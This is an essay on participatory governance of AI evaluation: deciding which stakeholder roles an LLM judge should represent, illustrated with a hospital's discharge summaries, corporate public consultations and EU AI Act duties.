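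Random selection means that nobody picks the individual members, but someone still has to choose the pool. A draw from the hospital's patients would leave out every relative and pharmacist who had never been a patient there. The result can also be skewed by who declines. If half the pool is over 65, and 2 per cent of older people accept an invitation compared with 6 per cent of younger people, only a quarter of the volunteers will be over 65. The organisers can correct for age by drawing separately from each age group, but then they have to decide which characteristics to correct for. Random selection therefore doesn't end the regress, but it reduces it to a few choices that outsiders can check.

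A third proposal is to let an existing democratic authority decide, such as a parliament or an elected health board. This ends the regress of choosing who decides at an institution that people already accept, which is often enough in practice even without a justification from first principles. The proposal fails for people who cannot vote, including children and many migrants, and for systems that operate across borders.

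Finally, the hospital could treat any list as provisional and let people challenge it. If the medical committee writes a poor list and the interpreters get themselves added within a month, it matters less that doctors wrote the first version. But the first list will stay in place unless people can find out that they are missing and somebody other than the original chooser rules on their challenge.

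These proposals work best together. The law can set a minimum for every list, a randomly drawn panel can settle the disputed roles, and people can remain free to challenge the result. This limits how long the first choosers' mistakes last, though it doesn't prove that they were the right people to choose.

### What AI companies have tried

Several AI companies now publish a charter, a document describing how their models should behave. A company can use a language model as an evaluator by having it grade outputs against the charter. Since 2023, companies have also tried different ways to consult outsiders about the rules.

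In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, ran Collective Constitutional AI, in which about 1,000 Americans used an online platform called Polis to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The participants had unusual freedom over what to write but no control over whether Anthropic used it. The organisers recruited a sample meant to resemble the adult population, although Peter and Devlin complain that they published little about the participants beyond where they lived. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the resulting principles. It acknowledged that they had little overlap with its own constitution, yet it adopted only one of them in its later models, a principle encouraging respect for disability rights.

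Meta's community forums on AI use deliberative polls, which survey participants before and after they discuss a subject. The 2023 forum, run with Stanford University, recruited 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and Meta decided what to do with the results. Unlike an ordinary survey, a deliberative poll shows what people think after they have had time to learn about the subject. But the participants don't draft rules, so it is hard to trace a change in a Meta product back to them.

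OpenAI's charter, the Model Spec, first appeared in 2024. By February 2025, OpenAI was running pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed both its models' behaviour and some proposed rules. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes the larger exercise that followed in August. The exercise recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All had to read English, but they could explain their answers in their own language.

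OpenAI chose prompts on which people might reasonably disagree and showed participants four possible responses to each. Three were meant to cover a range of realistic opinions, and GPT-4o wrote the fourth. Each participant ranked the responses to between five and 20 prompts, gave reasons, scored criteria that OpenAI had written and added their own. Participants didn't read the Model Spec, but a language model called the Model Spec Ranker ranked the same responses according to it. OpenAI was in effect comparing the public's rankings with those of an LLM judge.

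People agreed with the judge about 80 per cent of the time. If this figure counts pairs of responses, a typical participant and the judge ordered about five of the six pairs in each set of four responses the same way, compared with three expected by chance. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI warns that the judge's interpretation of the Spec depends on which model is used, and that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced it. Some of the agreement may therefore come from the judge's existing similarity to people rather than from the Spec matching their views.

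OpenAI then used two methods to turn the disagreements into proposed changes. In the first, a reasoning model suggested new wording and kept the suggestions that brought the judge into closer agreement with the participants. In the second, a researcher read the responses and wrote the proposals. The researcher noticed that participants would want the model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated method missed this, but no researcher could read a million people's answers.

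OpenAI's internal reviewers made the final decisions. They adopted some proposals, put others off and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. Rules at the top of the Spec's hierarchy were the least likely to change. The reviewers had a fair reason not to follow the rankings automatically, because participants had judged single conversations and couldn't see, for example, whether a more permissive rule would help someone manipulate voters on a mass scale. But OpenAI didn't take the final proposals back to the participants, so nobody knows whether they would have recognised them. It did publish the data, which lets outsiders check the interpretation. More recently, OpenAI has said that it is still investing in collective alignment and that the Spec changes with public feedback.

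Anthropic took a different approach with *Claude's Constitution*, published in 2026. It describes the document as the "final authority" on its vision for its model, Claude, and aims to make all its other guidance and training consistent with it. The company has also met thinkers from religious, philosophical and humanist traditions, and people of varied political beliefs. It says it held these meetings to learn how they have thought about good character, without aligning Claude to any one tradition. A theologian can explain ideas in conversation that rankings wouldn't show. But Anthropic chose whom to meet, and the people it met didn't vote on anything. Anthropic can also rewrite the constitution, though it may bind the staff who train Claude.

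The newest case is Microsoft AI's public consultation on its draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*. Gibson (2026) reports in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* that the draft appeared on 14 September 2026 and sets limits on the behaviour of Microsoft's in-house models. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the 37-page draft aims to keep people in control of very powerful AI and is meant to guide model development from 2027. Publishing a draft before it takes effect gives critics a better chance of influencing it than asking for comments afterwards, and they can object to any sentence in it. But an open consultation favours people who hear about it and have time to read 37 pages, and Microsoft wrote the text they are responding to. It is too early to know what their comments will change.

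In all five cases the company made the final decision. The cases differ in how early outsiders joined and what they could write, and the outsiders with the most freedom to write didn't have the most effect. A company that wants to show it has shared the decision should therefore publish the proposals it rejected and its reasons, since readers can't infer these from even a large number of participants.

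### An encyclopedia's editors set the standard

In a smaller case, an institution's own staff decided whose perspectives counted. For *Editorial Alignment*, Enni, Bilstrup and colleagues (2026) worked with a Nordic online encyclopedia that wanted a chatbot to answer questions using its articles. The researchers centred the work on editors because editors are professionally responsible for what the encyclopedia publishes and because the chatbot threatened to take over part of their job.

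Four senior editors attended a workshop in late 2025 and agreed that reliability mattered most. They also wanted a tone that suited young readers and people without an academic background, but couldn't describe it precisely enough for anyone to implement. At a second workshop, in spring 2026, the researchers gave four editors 20 answers that a prototype had given to real users. Three of these editors had attended the first workshop. Each editor corrected three answers as they would correct an article. The group then turned the corrections into a list of principles and resolved the contradictions between them.

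Next, the researchers showed the editors answers deliberately written in the wrong style, with a language model's help. One imitated a social media post with emojis, and another addressed the reader like a friend talking to a schoolchild. The editors reacted strongly, and when they explained why, they stated rules they hadn't been able to put into words before. A hospital could use the same technique, since pharmacists who struggle to describe a good medicines list may find it easy to say what is wrong with a bad one.

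The editors settled on five values, such as not talking down to the reader, and 12 rules. The rules required an opening paragraph that summarises the answer, and banned figurative language and addressing the reader directly. The developers rebuilt the chatbot's answers to match. Earlier versions were conversational, and one gave the history of some railway stations before stating that it couldn't supply train times. The new answers open with a summary in an impersonal style, followed by the detail.

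The result was closer to an ordinary encyclopedia article than anyone had expected. Management wanted the chatbot to reach young and less educated readers and would have accepted a looser style. The editors were willing to lose some of those readers, and one said that "it's okay for us to require our reader put in some work". The researchers see this as proof that the method revealed the editors' real values, and they are probably right. It also illustrates how a standard depends on who sets it. No readers took part, and the workshops didn't test whether readers understood the new answers better. It may be reasonable for an encyclopedia to ask its readers for some effort, because they can look elsewhere, but a patient who needs to know which tablets to stop has only one discharge summary.

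Enni and colleagues acknowledge that management owns the project and can override the standard or quietly lower its priority without the editors' consent. The editors influenced the standard's design but had no power over how it was used. The researchers suggest making the editors formal co-owners, requiring an editorial procedure before anyone sets the standard aside, and repeating the workshops regularly. These changes would protect the editors from management, but readers would need their own formal role in the decisions.

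### Influence without power

In 1969, the American writer Sherry Arnstein set out a "ladder of citizen participation" with eight rungs. Manipulation and therapy are at the bottom, where officials try to win people over or cure them of their opinions. Arnstein called the next three rungs, informing, consultation and placation, tokenism because people may speak but can't make anyone act. Partnership, delegated power and citizen control are at the top. Mushkani and colleagues place users of ordinary AI systems at informing or consultation at best. Elmqvist and colleagues cite a 2023 review by Corbett and others, which found that most research on participatory AI informs or consults people and seldom shares control with them.

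Critics call the worst of this participation-washing, which means involving people to look inclusive while denying them real influence. They complain partly that such participation does nothing, but a more serious worry is that it does harm, because it can make a decision harder to oppose. If the hospital has a patient panel, a manager can answer a later complaint by saying that patients approved the judge, even if the panel met once and discussed only minor details such as the font. Makovska, Fletcher and Stoyanovich (2025), in *ONION*, summarise related warnings from earlier research, including that companies may co-opt participation and that it may replace democratic government. For example, a parliament might delay a law on AI because companies already appear to be consulting the public.

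Much of what companies call participation is paid annotation work, and annotators with strict quality targets tend to give the answers they think the client expects. Peter and Devlin use this to explain why a more varied group of annotators may not bring in more varied views. A hospital that pays patient raters should therefore base their pay on the time they spend, not on whether they agree.

The critics can ask for too much, because a consultation can be honest even when someone else makes the decision. Under Coyne's distinction, a panel can supply evidence without having authority, and a doctor who asks 60 patients whether a sentence is clear doesn't owe them a vote on the budget. Peter and Devlin also note that Delgado and others, who ranked forms of participation by how much they involve people, didn't treat a complete transfer of ownership as the necessary goal. A consultation is deceptive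 when people have less power than they are told they have. Anthropic's adoption of one public principle would be a modest result for a research experiment, but it would break a promise if the company had told participants that they were writing its constitution.

### How far participation can reach into a general-purpose model

A hospital can't give its patients control over most of what its AI judge has learned, even if it sincerely wants to. Training a large general-purpose model can cost more than a billion dollars, and Elmqvist and colleagues accept that no community process can realistically overcome the barriers of capital and scale. They focus on the systems that others build on such models.

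Suresh and others call the limit on participation a "participatory ceiling" and divide the possibilities into three layers, which Makovska and colleagues describe. The surface layer concerns a particular task. At the hospital, it is the judge's rubric, which patients can change in a week. The "subfloor" concerns a whole field, and might be a medical model that many hospitals share, governed by a body that includes patients' groups. The foundation is the general model underneath, over which a few hundred patients have almost no influence. Some of that model's leanings may remain in the judge, however carefully patients write its rubric.

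Participants can sometimes be more involved. Elmqvist and colleagues describe a 2020 project in which contributors with no formal training helped build translation systems for more than 30 African languages and produced new datasets and tests. Translation suits this approach because every fluent speaker is an expert and a good translation is fairly easy to recognise. Contributors to a general chatbot would find it much harder to agree on what a good answer is.

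From the same limits, Peter and Devlin draw the more radical conclusion that alignment, the work of fitting a model's behaviour to chosen values, should be decentralised. They start from the philosopher Michel Foucault's idea that power and knowledge reinforce each other. Only rich organisations can train the largest models, and alignment lets them decide which of the many views in the training data a model will repeat. The model then spreads these views rapidly, they come to seem normal, and the organisations gain influence. Making the training data more inclusive doesn't break the cycle, because the same organisations still decide how to use it.

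Peter and Devlin want communities to align models for their own purposes, with attention to context, pluralism and participation. Context means stating whom a model is aligned with and what for, instead of claiming that it suits everyone. Pluralism means leaving room for conflicting views instead of averaging them. Participation means giving people some control over training and evaluation. To illustrate the need for context, Peter and Devlin compare a chatbot that advises voters, where balance between parties is essential, with a character in a video game about pirates, where it would be pointless. Communities can already do some of this with models whose weights anyone can download.

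The argument is persuasive for local rules, such as whether a summary should use the word "query". Decentralisation is weaker as a cure for unequal power, because small institutions have hierarchies too. The encyclopedia took control of its chatbot's style from a technology company and gave it to four editors, but its readers had no more say than before. A community might also use its freedom to remove protections for people it dislikes. Decentralisation therefore needs minimum rights that no community can waive, so some central authority has to remain. Peter and Devlin accept that their proposals can't replace wider social change.

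### Expertise, speed, cost and outvoted minorities

A common objection to sharing the decision, that ordinary people don't understand AI, is partly right. Enni and colleagues observe that people who don't know what a system can do tend to react to it instead of evaluating it. Teaching them takes time. But the editors, who were experts, also couldn't state their own standard until they had worked through examples. So patients and professionals alike need real drafts, a clear explanation of what the judge can change, and an expert available to answer questions. A panel can leave purely technical questions to experts. Mushkani and colleagues concede that healthcare may need technical oversight and legal accountability that limit participation.

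A better objection is that panels are slow. Developers may release several new models before a panel has started work. Yet the rules that people care about change more slowly than the models. "Say clearly which drugs the patient should stop" will still be a good rule for next year's software. The hospital can have a standing panel review the rules twice a year and let the LLM judge apply them in between. Management must still be able to switch off a dangerous judge at once, but it should then have to explain the decision to the panel so that it doesn't routinely make policy through emergency decisions.

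The cost of a panel per summary depends on the size of the institution. If a panel of 30 people meets for three days and each member is paid 150 US dollars a day, their pay comes to 13,500 dollars. For a hospital that writes 20,000 summaries a year, that is about 68 cents per summary, not counting staff time and room hire. A small clinic that writes 500 would pay 27 dollars per summary and couldn't justify it, so clinics of that size should share a panel, as they do laboratories.

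Protecting minorities is the hardest of the four, because the majority on even a perfectly representative panel can outvote patients who need interpreters on every question. One remedy is to require support from each group. Polis groups voters by how they voted, and can rank statements by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement. The figures in this table are invented, and the large group has 80 per cent of the voters.

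| Statement | Large group agrees | Small group agrees | All voters agree | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use standard medical abbreviations | 90% | 20% | 76% | 0.18 |
| Explain every change to a drug | 65% | 60% | 64% | 0.39 |
| Print the summary in the patient's language | 30% | 95% | 43% | 0.29 |

A simple count ranks abbreviations first and the patient's language last, while the product ranks the explanation of drug changes first and abbreviations last. The product is fairer to the small group, but the patient's language, that group's most important request, still comes second because most of the large group didn't need it. A rule that rewards broad agreement tends to favour what everybody wants a little over what a few people need badly. It also protects only groups whose votes form a visible pattern.

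Some protections therefore shouldn't depend on a vote. A legislature can give every patient a right to information they can understand, and a court can enforce that right against a hospital whose panel disagrees. Legislatures can neglect minorities too, which is a reason to let patients' groups bring cases themselves.

### Dividing the decision at the hospital

The hospital can give each decision to the people with the best claim to it, so it doesn't have to find one body that is fit to decide everything.

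| Decision | Who decides | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a dose or a date is correct | Clinicians with the full record | They can check the answer |
| Whether patients can follow the instructions | Nobody votes; patients take a reading test | The answer depends on what they understand |
| Which disputed roles to include, and how much weight each group gets | A panel drawn at random from patients, carers and local residents, with reserved places for people who need interpreters | Management has an interest in the result, and no expert knows the answer |
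| Whether a summary may name a relative beside a diagnosis | The law first, then the panel within its limits | The relative can't attend and would probably be outvoted |
| Which drafting software to buy | Management, after publishing each role's scores | It controls the budget and has to answer for it |
| How the underlying language model behaves in general | The developer, within limits set by a regulator | The hospital can't retrain it |

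Someone still has to decide which row a new question belongs in. Suppose the software starts adding a line about how likely each patient is to return to hospital within a month. Management may call this a product feature, the doctors may call it a clinical prediction, and the panel may call it a judgement about what patients should be told. Each description would give the decision to the group that proposed it. The hospital should let the panel choose the row, because it is the only one of the three that neither bought the software nor has to use it.

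## Keeping, changing and contesting the list

The hospital's role list will soon need revising, whoever decides what goes on it. Staff leave, the supplier updates its software, and in two years nobody may remember why the list includes interpreters but not insurers. The hospital should therefore treat the list as a controlled document, which means that only named people can change it, every version has a number and a date, and old versions stay on file.

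### What an entry records

An entry should tell a stranger enough to check the decision behind it. This one is invented but complete.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Role | Community pharmacist |
| Why it is on the list | Dispenses drugs from the summary and has to work out which old ones the patient should stop; a family doctor suggested the role |
| Who speaks for it | 14 pharmacists from 11 pharmacies, recruited through their local association |
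| How the hospital gets its verdicts | Each pharmacist rates drafts for an hour; an LLM judge then checks every draft for the faults they listed, having caught all 30 faults planted in its last test |
| Weight | 40 per cent of the score for medicines, 10 per cent for clarity, none for tone; may block a draft that omits a stopped drug |
| Known gaps | Nobody from an online pharmacy; nobody has tested the judge on children's summaries |
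| Date | Version 3, 12 October 2026; next review by October 2027 |
| Person answerable | The patient safety officer, by name |

Teams will be tempted to leave the entry for gaps blank, but a blank could mean either that there are no gaps or that nobody looked for them. If the hospital finds none, the entry should say what it checked.

Rejected candidates need entries too, with reasons that the people left out can dispute.

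| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Candidate | Insurance assessor |
| Claimed stake | Uses summaries to settle patients' claims |
| What the hospital checked | Insurers received 240 of last year's 20,000 summaries, each at the patient's request |
| Decision and reason | Rejected, because summaries are for the patient's care, and assessors might reward details, such as past drinking, that the next doctor doesn't need |
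| Who decided | The panel, by 22 votes to 6; the minority feared that vague diagnoses would delay payments |
| Protection instead | Patients can ask for a correction before a summary goes to an insurer |
| What would reopen the question | The hospital starts sending summaries to insurers automatically |
| Date and person answerable | 12 October 2026; the patient safety officer |

*AI Sustainability in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023) is a good source of further questions. This workbook from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, is mainly for civil servants. A team first describes its project and analyses the stakeholders, including which groups have little influence. It then considers how its members' backgrounds might limit what they notice, and which missing viewpoints would help. Finally, it chooses how far to involve people, from informing or consulting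 them to making them partners or decision-makers. The team records its answers in a report and revises it after each assessment of the project's impact.

The hospital should copy the last step and add the level of involvement to each entry. Like Arnstein's ladder, the workbook ranks consultation low, so a hospital that only asks its pharmacists for ratings couldn't call them partners. Under the workbook, teams also record their reasons when time or money forces them to compromise on participation. Its main weakness is that the team does the first analysis itself, using planning documents and desk research. Team members who reflect on their backgrounds may realize that none of them has needed an interpreter, but they won't learn what interpreters know that way.

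### Who may change an entry

In the earlier comparison of two summaries, removing patients with limited English raised summary A's average from 7.0 to 8.3, although its text stayed the same. A manager whose bonus depends on that average has a reason to call those patients' ratings unreliable, and may sincerely believe they are. The person who keeps the list therefore shouldn't buy, sell or manage the drafting software, and nobody should judge that person's work by the software's scores. The patient safety officer is a better choice than the head of digital services.

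The software's managers may object that they know the most about it, but they can still propose changes and supply evidence, as long as someone else approves the changes. A clinic too small to have different people propose and approve changes could exchange lists with a neighbouring clinic, and each could approve the other's changes.

The approval a change needs should depend on what it can affect. The keeper can correct a phone number without approval. Replacing the language model behind a judge also requires a new test against people in each role, because even a routine update can change verdicts. Adding, removing or splitting a role, or changing its weight, should go to the panel. Whoever proposes the change should explain it and attach a few drafts whose verdicts would change, with the suppliers' names removed. The panel should vote before anyone calculates which supplier would benefit.

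### Software for negotiating criteria

Much the same procedure can apply to the judge's rubric, and researchers have begun to build tools for it. For *MultEval*, Chiang, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) first interviewed ten people who had evaluated language models in teams. The teams had clear hierarchies, and one dominant person or group usually had the final say. One interviewee recalled that colleagues "just picked some" of the requirements, choosing those they thought a model could handle.

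In the researchers' tool, MultEval, a team member can privately try out a new wording for a criterion, see how it changes the judge's verdicts, and then submit it as a proposal with examples. Colleagues comment and vote, and an administrator accepts or rejects it. The team can also mark important examples, which the tool tests again after every change. A timeline shows each version of a criterion and the role of the person who changed it.

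MultEval also labels proposals by the kind of disagreement that may lie behind them. People may differ in what they take a word to mean, how they expect the judge to apply a criterion, what information they have, what they want to achieve, or their taste. The distinction is useful because rewording can settle a dispute about meaning but not one about goals. At the hospital, disputes about goals should go to the panel. The labels are unreliable. When two researchers labelled 40 AI-written proposals, their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) ranged from −0.09 for taste to 0.48 for meaning. The software's agreement with the labels they settled on ranged from about 0.23 to 0.61. Chiang and colleagues offer the labels only as a way to start a discussion.

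In a trial of the tool, four teaching experts had 30 minutes to write criteria for a chatbot that advises instructors. At first they didn't want an administrator because, as one put it, "we're all equal", but they soon chose one. Some thought he would decide which criteria to include, while he thought his job was only to keep things organised. The experts also doubted whether small changes of wording affected the judge, and had no time to test this systematically.

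These four shared a profession and an employer and disagreed very little. The researchers call the trial a best case, and it can't show how well the tool would work in a real conflict, such as one between doctors who want a full family history and relatives who want privacy. But if even friendly colleagues misunderstand who decides, the hospital should write down the administrator's powers before giving anyone an "accept" button. It should also adopt the researchers' proposal to replace "like" and "dislike" with separate buttons for "reviewed", "support" and "block". Only people with an account can make proposals, so the tool doesn't help groups the team never invited.

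### Keeping scores comparable

A system can improve and still score lower if the list changes. In an invented example, a hospital's drafts averaged 7.0 last year under version 1 of the list and average 6.8 this year under version 2, which gives more weight to patients with limited English. To find out whether the drafts have declined, the hospital scores a stored sample of last year's drafts under version 2 and some of this year's under version 1.

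| | Version 1 of the list | Version 2 of the list |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's drafts | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| This year's drafts | 7.1 | 6.8 |

The drafts have improved under both lists. The apparent fall of 0.2 combines a gain from the software with a larger drop from the change of list:

6.8 − 7.0 = (6.8 − 6.2) + (6.2 − 7.0) = 0.6 − 0.8

The hospital should publish all four averages. The gain is only 0.1 under the old list, which suggests that most of the improvement is in what patients with limited English care about.

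The hospital can apply new weights in minutes if it has kept each role's scores for each draft, but it can't apply them if it kept only the averages. Adding a role takes longer because people in that role have to rate stored drafts. A sample of 100 drafts is usually enough. If the changes in individual drafts' scores under the new list have a standard deviation of 1 point, the hospital can estimate the average change to within about 0.2 points.

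New raters may be stricter than the people they replace, so both groups should rate some of the same drafts. The hospital also has to remove patients' details from the stored drafts and keep the drafts away from the supplier, which could otherwise adjust its software to them.

Re-scoring corrects the verdicts collected under the old list, but it doesn't change a model already trained on the original verdicts. That model will keep reflecting the old list's priorities until its developer trains it again.

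### Events that should force a review

A yearly review is the minimum, because people who don't know about the software won't complain about it. Some events shouldn't wait that long.

| Event | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| New users | The maternity ward starts using the drafts | Consider midwives and new mothers as roles |
| New country | A hospital abroad buys the judge | Search for roles again there, because different people may handle the summaries |
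| Complaint | A care home says drafts omit the time of the last dose | Check whether any role on the list would have noticed |
| Incident | A patient takes a drug that the hospital had stopped | Trace what each role's verdict was and what happened to it |

After an incident, the remedy depends on where the warning failed. If nobody on the list noticed the fault, the list may be missing a role. If the pharmacists noticed it but the average hid their low score, they need more weight or a right to block. If they blocked the draft and a doctor sent it anyway, changing the list won't help, and the hospital has to review who can override a block.

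### An appeal for people left out

Anyone should be able to appeal, including an association acting for people who can't. They shouldn't need to understand AI or prove that the software has already harmed them. The hospital could print a phone number and a postal address on every summary and accept appeals in any language. It should acknowledge an appeal within a week and decide it within a month, or within days if patients may be in danger.

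Suppose an association of Deaf people complains that the summaries tell patients to ring the ward if they get worse. The keeper of the list might reply that the existing role for patients in general covers Deaf patients. A short test would be better than an argument. Suppose the hospital asks 14 Deaf patients to mark 30 drafts, and they reject nine that every other role accepted, all because the only contact is a phone number. The appeal should then succeed, but the hospital needn't add a new role. It could fix this fault at once by requiring every summary to include a number for text messages, and then ask whether the Deaf raters had found other faults.

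The panel can hear appeals against the keeper, but someone outside the panel, such as another hospital's panel or a health ombudsman, needs to hear appeals against the panel. Whoever hears an appeal should give a written answer with reasons, and that answer should go into the role list whether or not the appeal succeeds. One letter that identifies a real danger should count for at least as much as ten thousand identical emails from a campaign.

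### What law and standards require

The EU AI Act's *Article 27* comes closest to making a role list a legal duty. Before certain organisations first use a high-risk AI system, they must assess its effects on fundamental rights. They must name the categories of people and groups the system is likely to affect, the specific risks of harm to them, and the arrangements for complaints, but the article doesn't require them to consult those people. They must also send the results to the supervising authority and update the information when it changes. The duty covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance.

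As of December 2026, the duty doesn't yet apply. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) dates the change to 27 July. Under the amended text on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law website, high-risk systems already in use by the new date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. An organisation can also reuse relevant parts of its data protection assessment.

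Article 27 probably doesn't cover the discharge summaries, because it applies only to uses listed in Annex III of the Act. According to Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026), the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat software that prioritises emergency patients as high-risk, but not tools for managing appointments or transcribing emergency calls. Drafting software looks closer to a transcription tool. It could still be high-risk if it counted as a medical device, but Article 27 doesn't cover that route.

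Whether the Act applies to an evaluator depends on how the evaluator is used. The draft guidelines allow several linked AI systems to count as one, so a judge that decides which triage recommendations a nurse sees could be part of a high-risk system. A judge that only helps a hospital compare products before buying one is probably outside the Act. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act exempts AI made and used solely for scientific research and development. That exemption might cover a university's experimental judge, but not one a hospital uses in its daily work.

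Article 10 of the Act sets quality criteria for the data used to train and test high-risk systems, including that the data should represent the people on whom the system will be used, but it doesn't specify whose opinion of an output counts. The amending law lets providers and deployers of any AI system process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A hospital may need such data to check whether its AI judge agrees less often with some groups of patients.

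Five other texts are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) is an international guide to assessing the impact of AI systems. IEEE 7000 (2021) is an engineering standard for building ethical values into a design, and ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148 (2018) covers requirements engineering. NIST, the US standards agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. HUDERIA, which a Council of Europe committee adopted in 2024, is a method for assessing risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

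| Text | What it asks for | System or evaluator? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 27 | The groups likely to be affected, the risks to them and a way to complain | The system, and an evaluator only if it forms part of one |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | A record of interested parties, and of benefits and harms to them, with set times for reassessment | The system |
| IEEE 7000 | Direct and indirect stakeholders, and their values traced through to requirements | The system |
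| ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148 | Stakeholders throughout the system's life, and the source of each requirement | The system |
| NIST framework | Consultation of affected communities during assessments where necessary, and their problem reports and appeals built into the evaluation measures | Both |
| HUDERIA | Analysis of stakeholders, reflection on the team's own position, and engagement with people affected | The system |

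Only the NIST framework deals directly with how an organisation evaluates its AI. It asks organisations to check whether their measures work and to make sure that any evaluation with human participants represents the relevant population. A hospital could fully follow the other five for its drafting software and still score the drafts with an LLM judge that reflects only doctors' perspectives. The simplest fix is to treat the judge as a separate AI system. The hospital can then apply ISO/IEC 42005 to the judge and ask who would be harmed if it gave a bad draft a high score.

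### Whether to publish the list

The main reason to publish the list is to let people challenge it. Kallina and colleagues found that official guidance includes public scrutiny among the expected benefits of stakeholder involvement. Other hospitals can also borrow the entries, and may recognise a gap from their own experience.

Keeping the list secret doesn't prevent lobbying, and it favours people with private access. The supplier's sales staff can probably find out who is on the list by asking the medical director, which a carers' association can't do. A published list may still invite lobbying. For example, a drug company might fund a patients' group that asks for summaries to use brand names. The hospital should therefore publish each request for a change, along with who made it and who funds them.

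A more serious objection is that suppliers will tune their software to the judge. Sometimes the hospital wants this, as when pharmacists ask for a list of stopped drugs and the supplier adds an accurate one. Tuning becomes a problem when the software can score well without giving accurate information, for example by adding "No drugs stopped" to every draft whose notes don't mention the subject. A judge that only checks for the heading would pass all of these drafts, and some patients would go on taking drugs they should have stopped.

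The hospital can limit this by publishing what it wants from the drafts but not how it tests them. The roles, reasons, weights, known gaps, rejected candidates and results of appeals should be public. The judge's exact prompt, the stored drafts and the planted faults should stay private, though an outside auditor should be able to inspect them. The raters' names should also stay private, to protect them from pressure. Each year, the hospital should also give new drafts to pharmacists and patients and count the mistakes they make when reading them. If the judge's scores have risen by a point but readers make as many mistakes as before, the supplier has probably learned to raise the scores without helping readers.

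The hardest decision is whether to publish the weights. If a supplier knows that patients with limited English count for only 5 per cent of a score, it can work out that ignoring them will barely lower the score. But those patients need the same figure to show that the hospital has undervalued them. The hospital should publish the weights, and if a weight would encourage suppliers to neglect a group, it should raise that weight or set a minimum score for the group.
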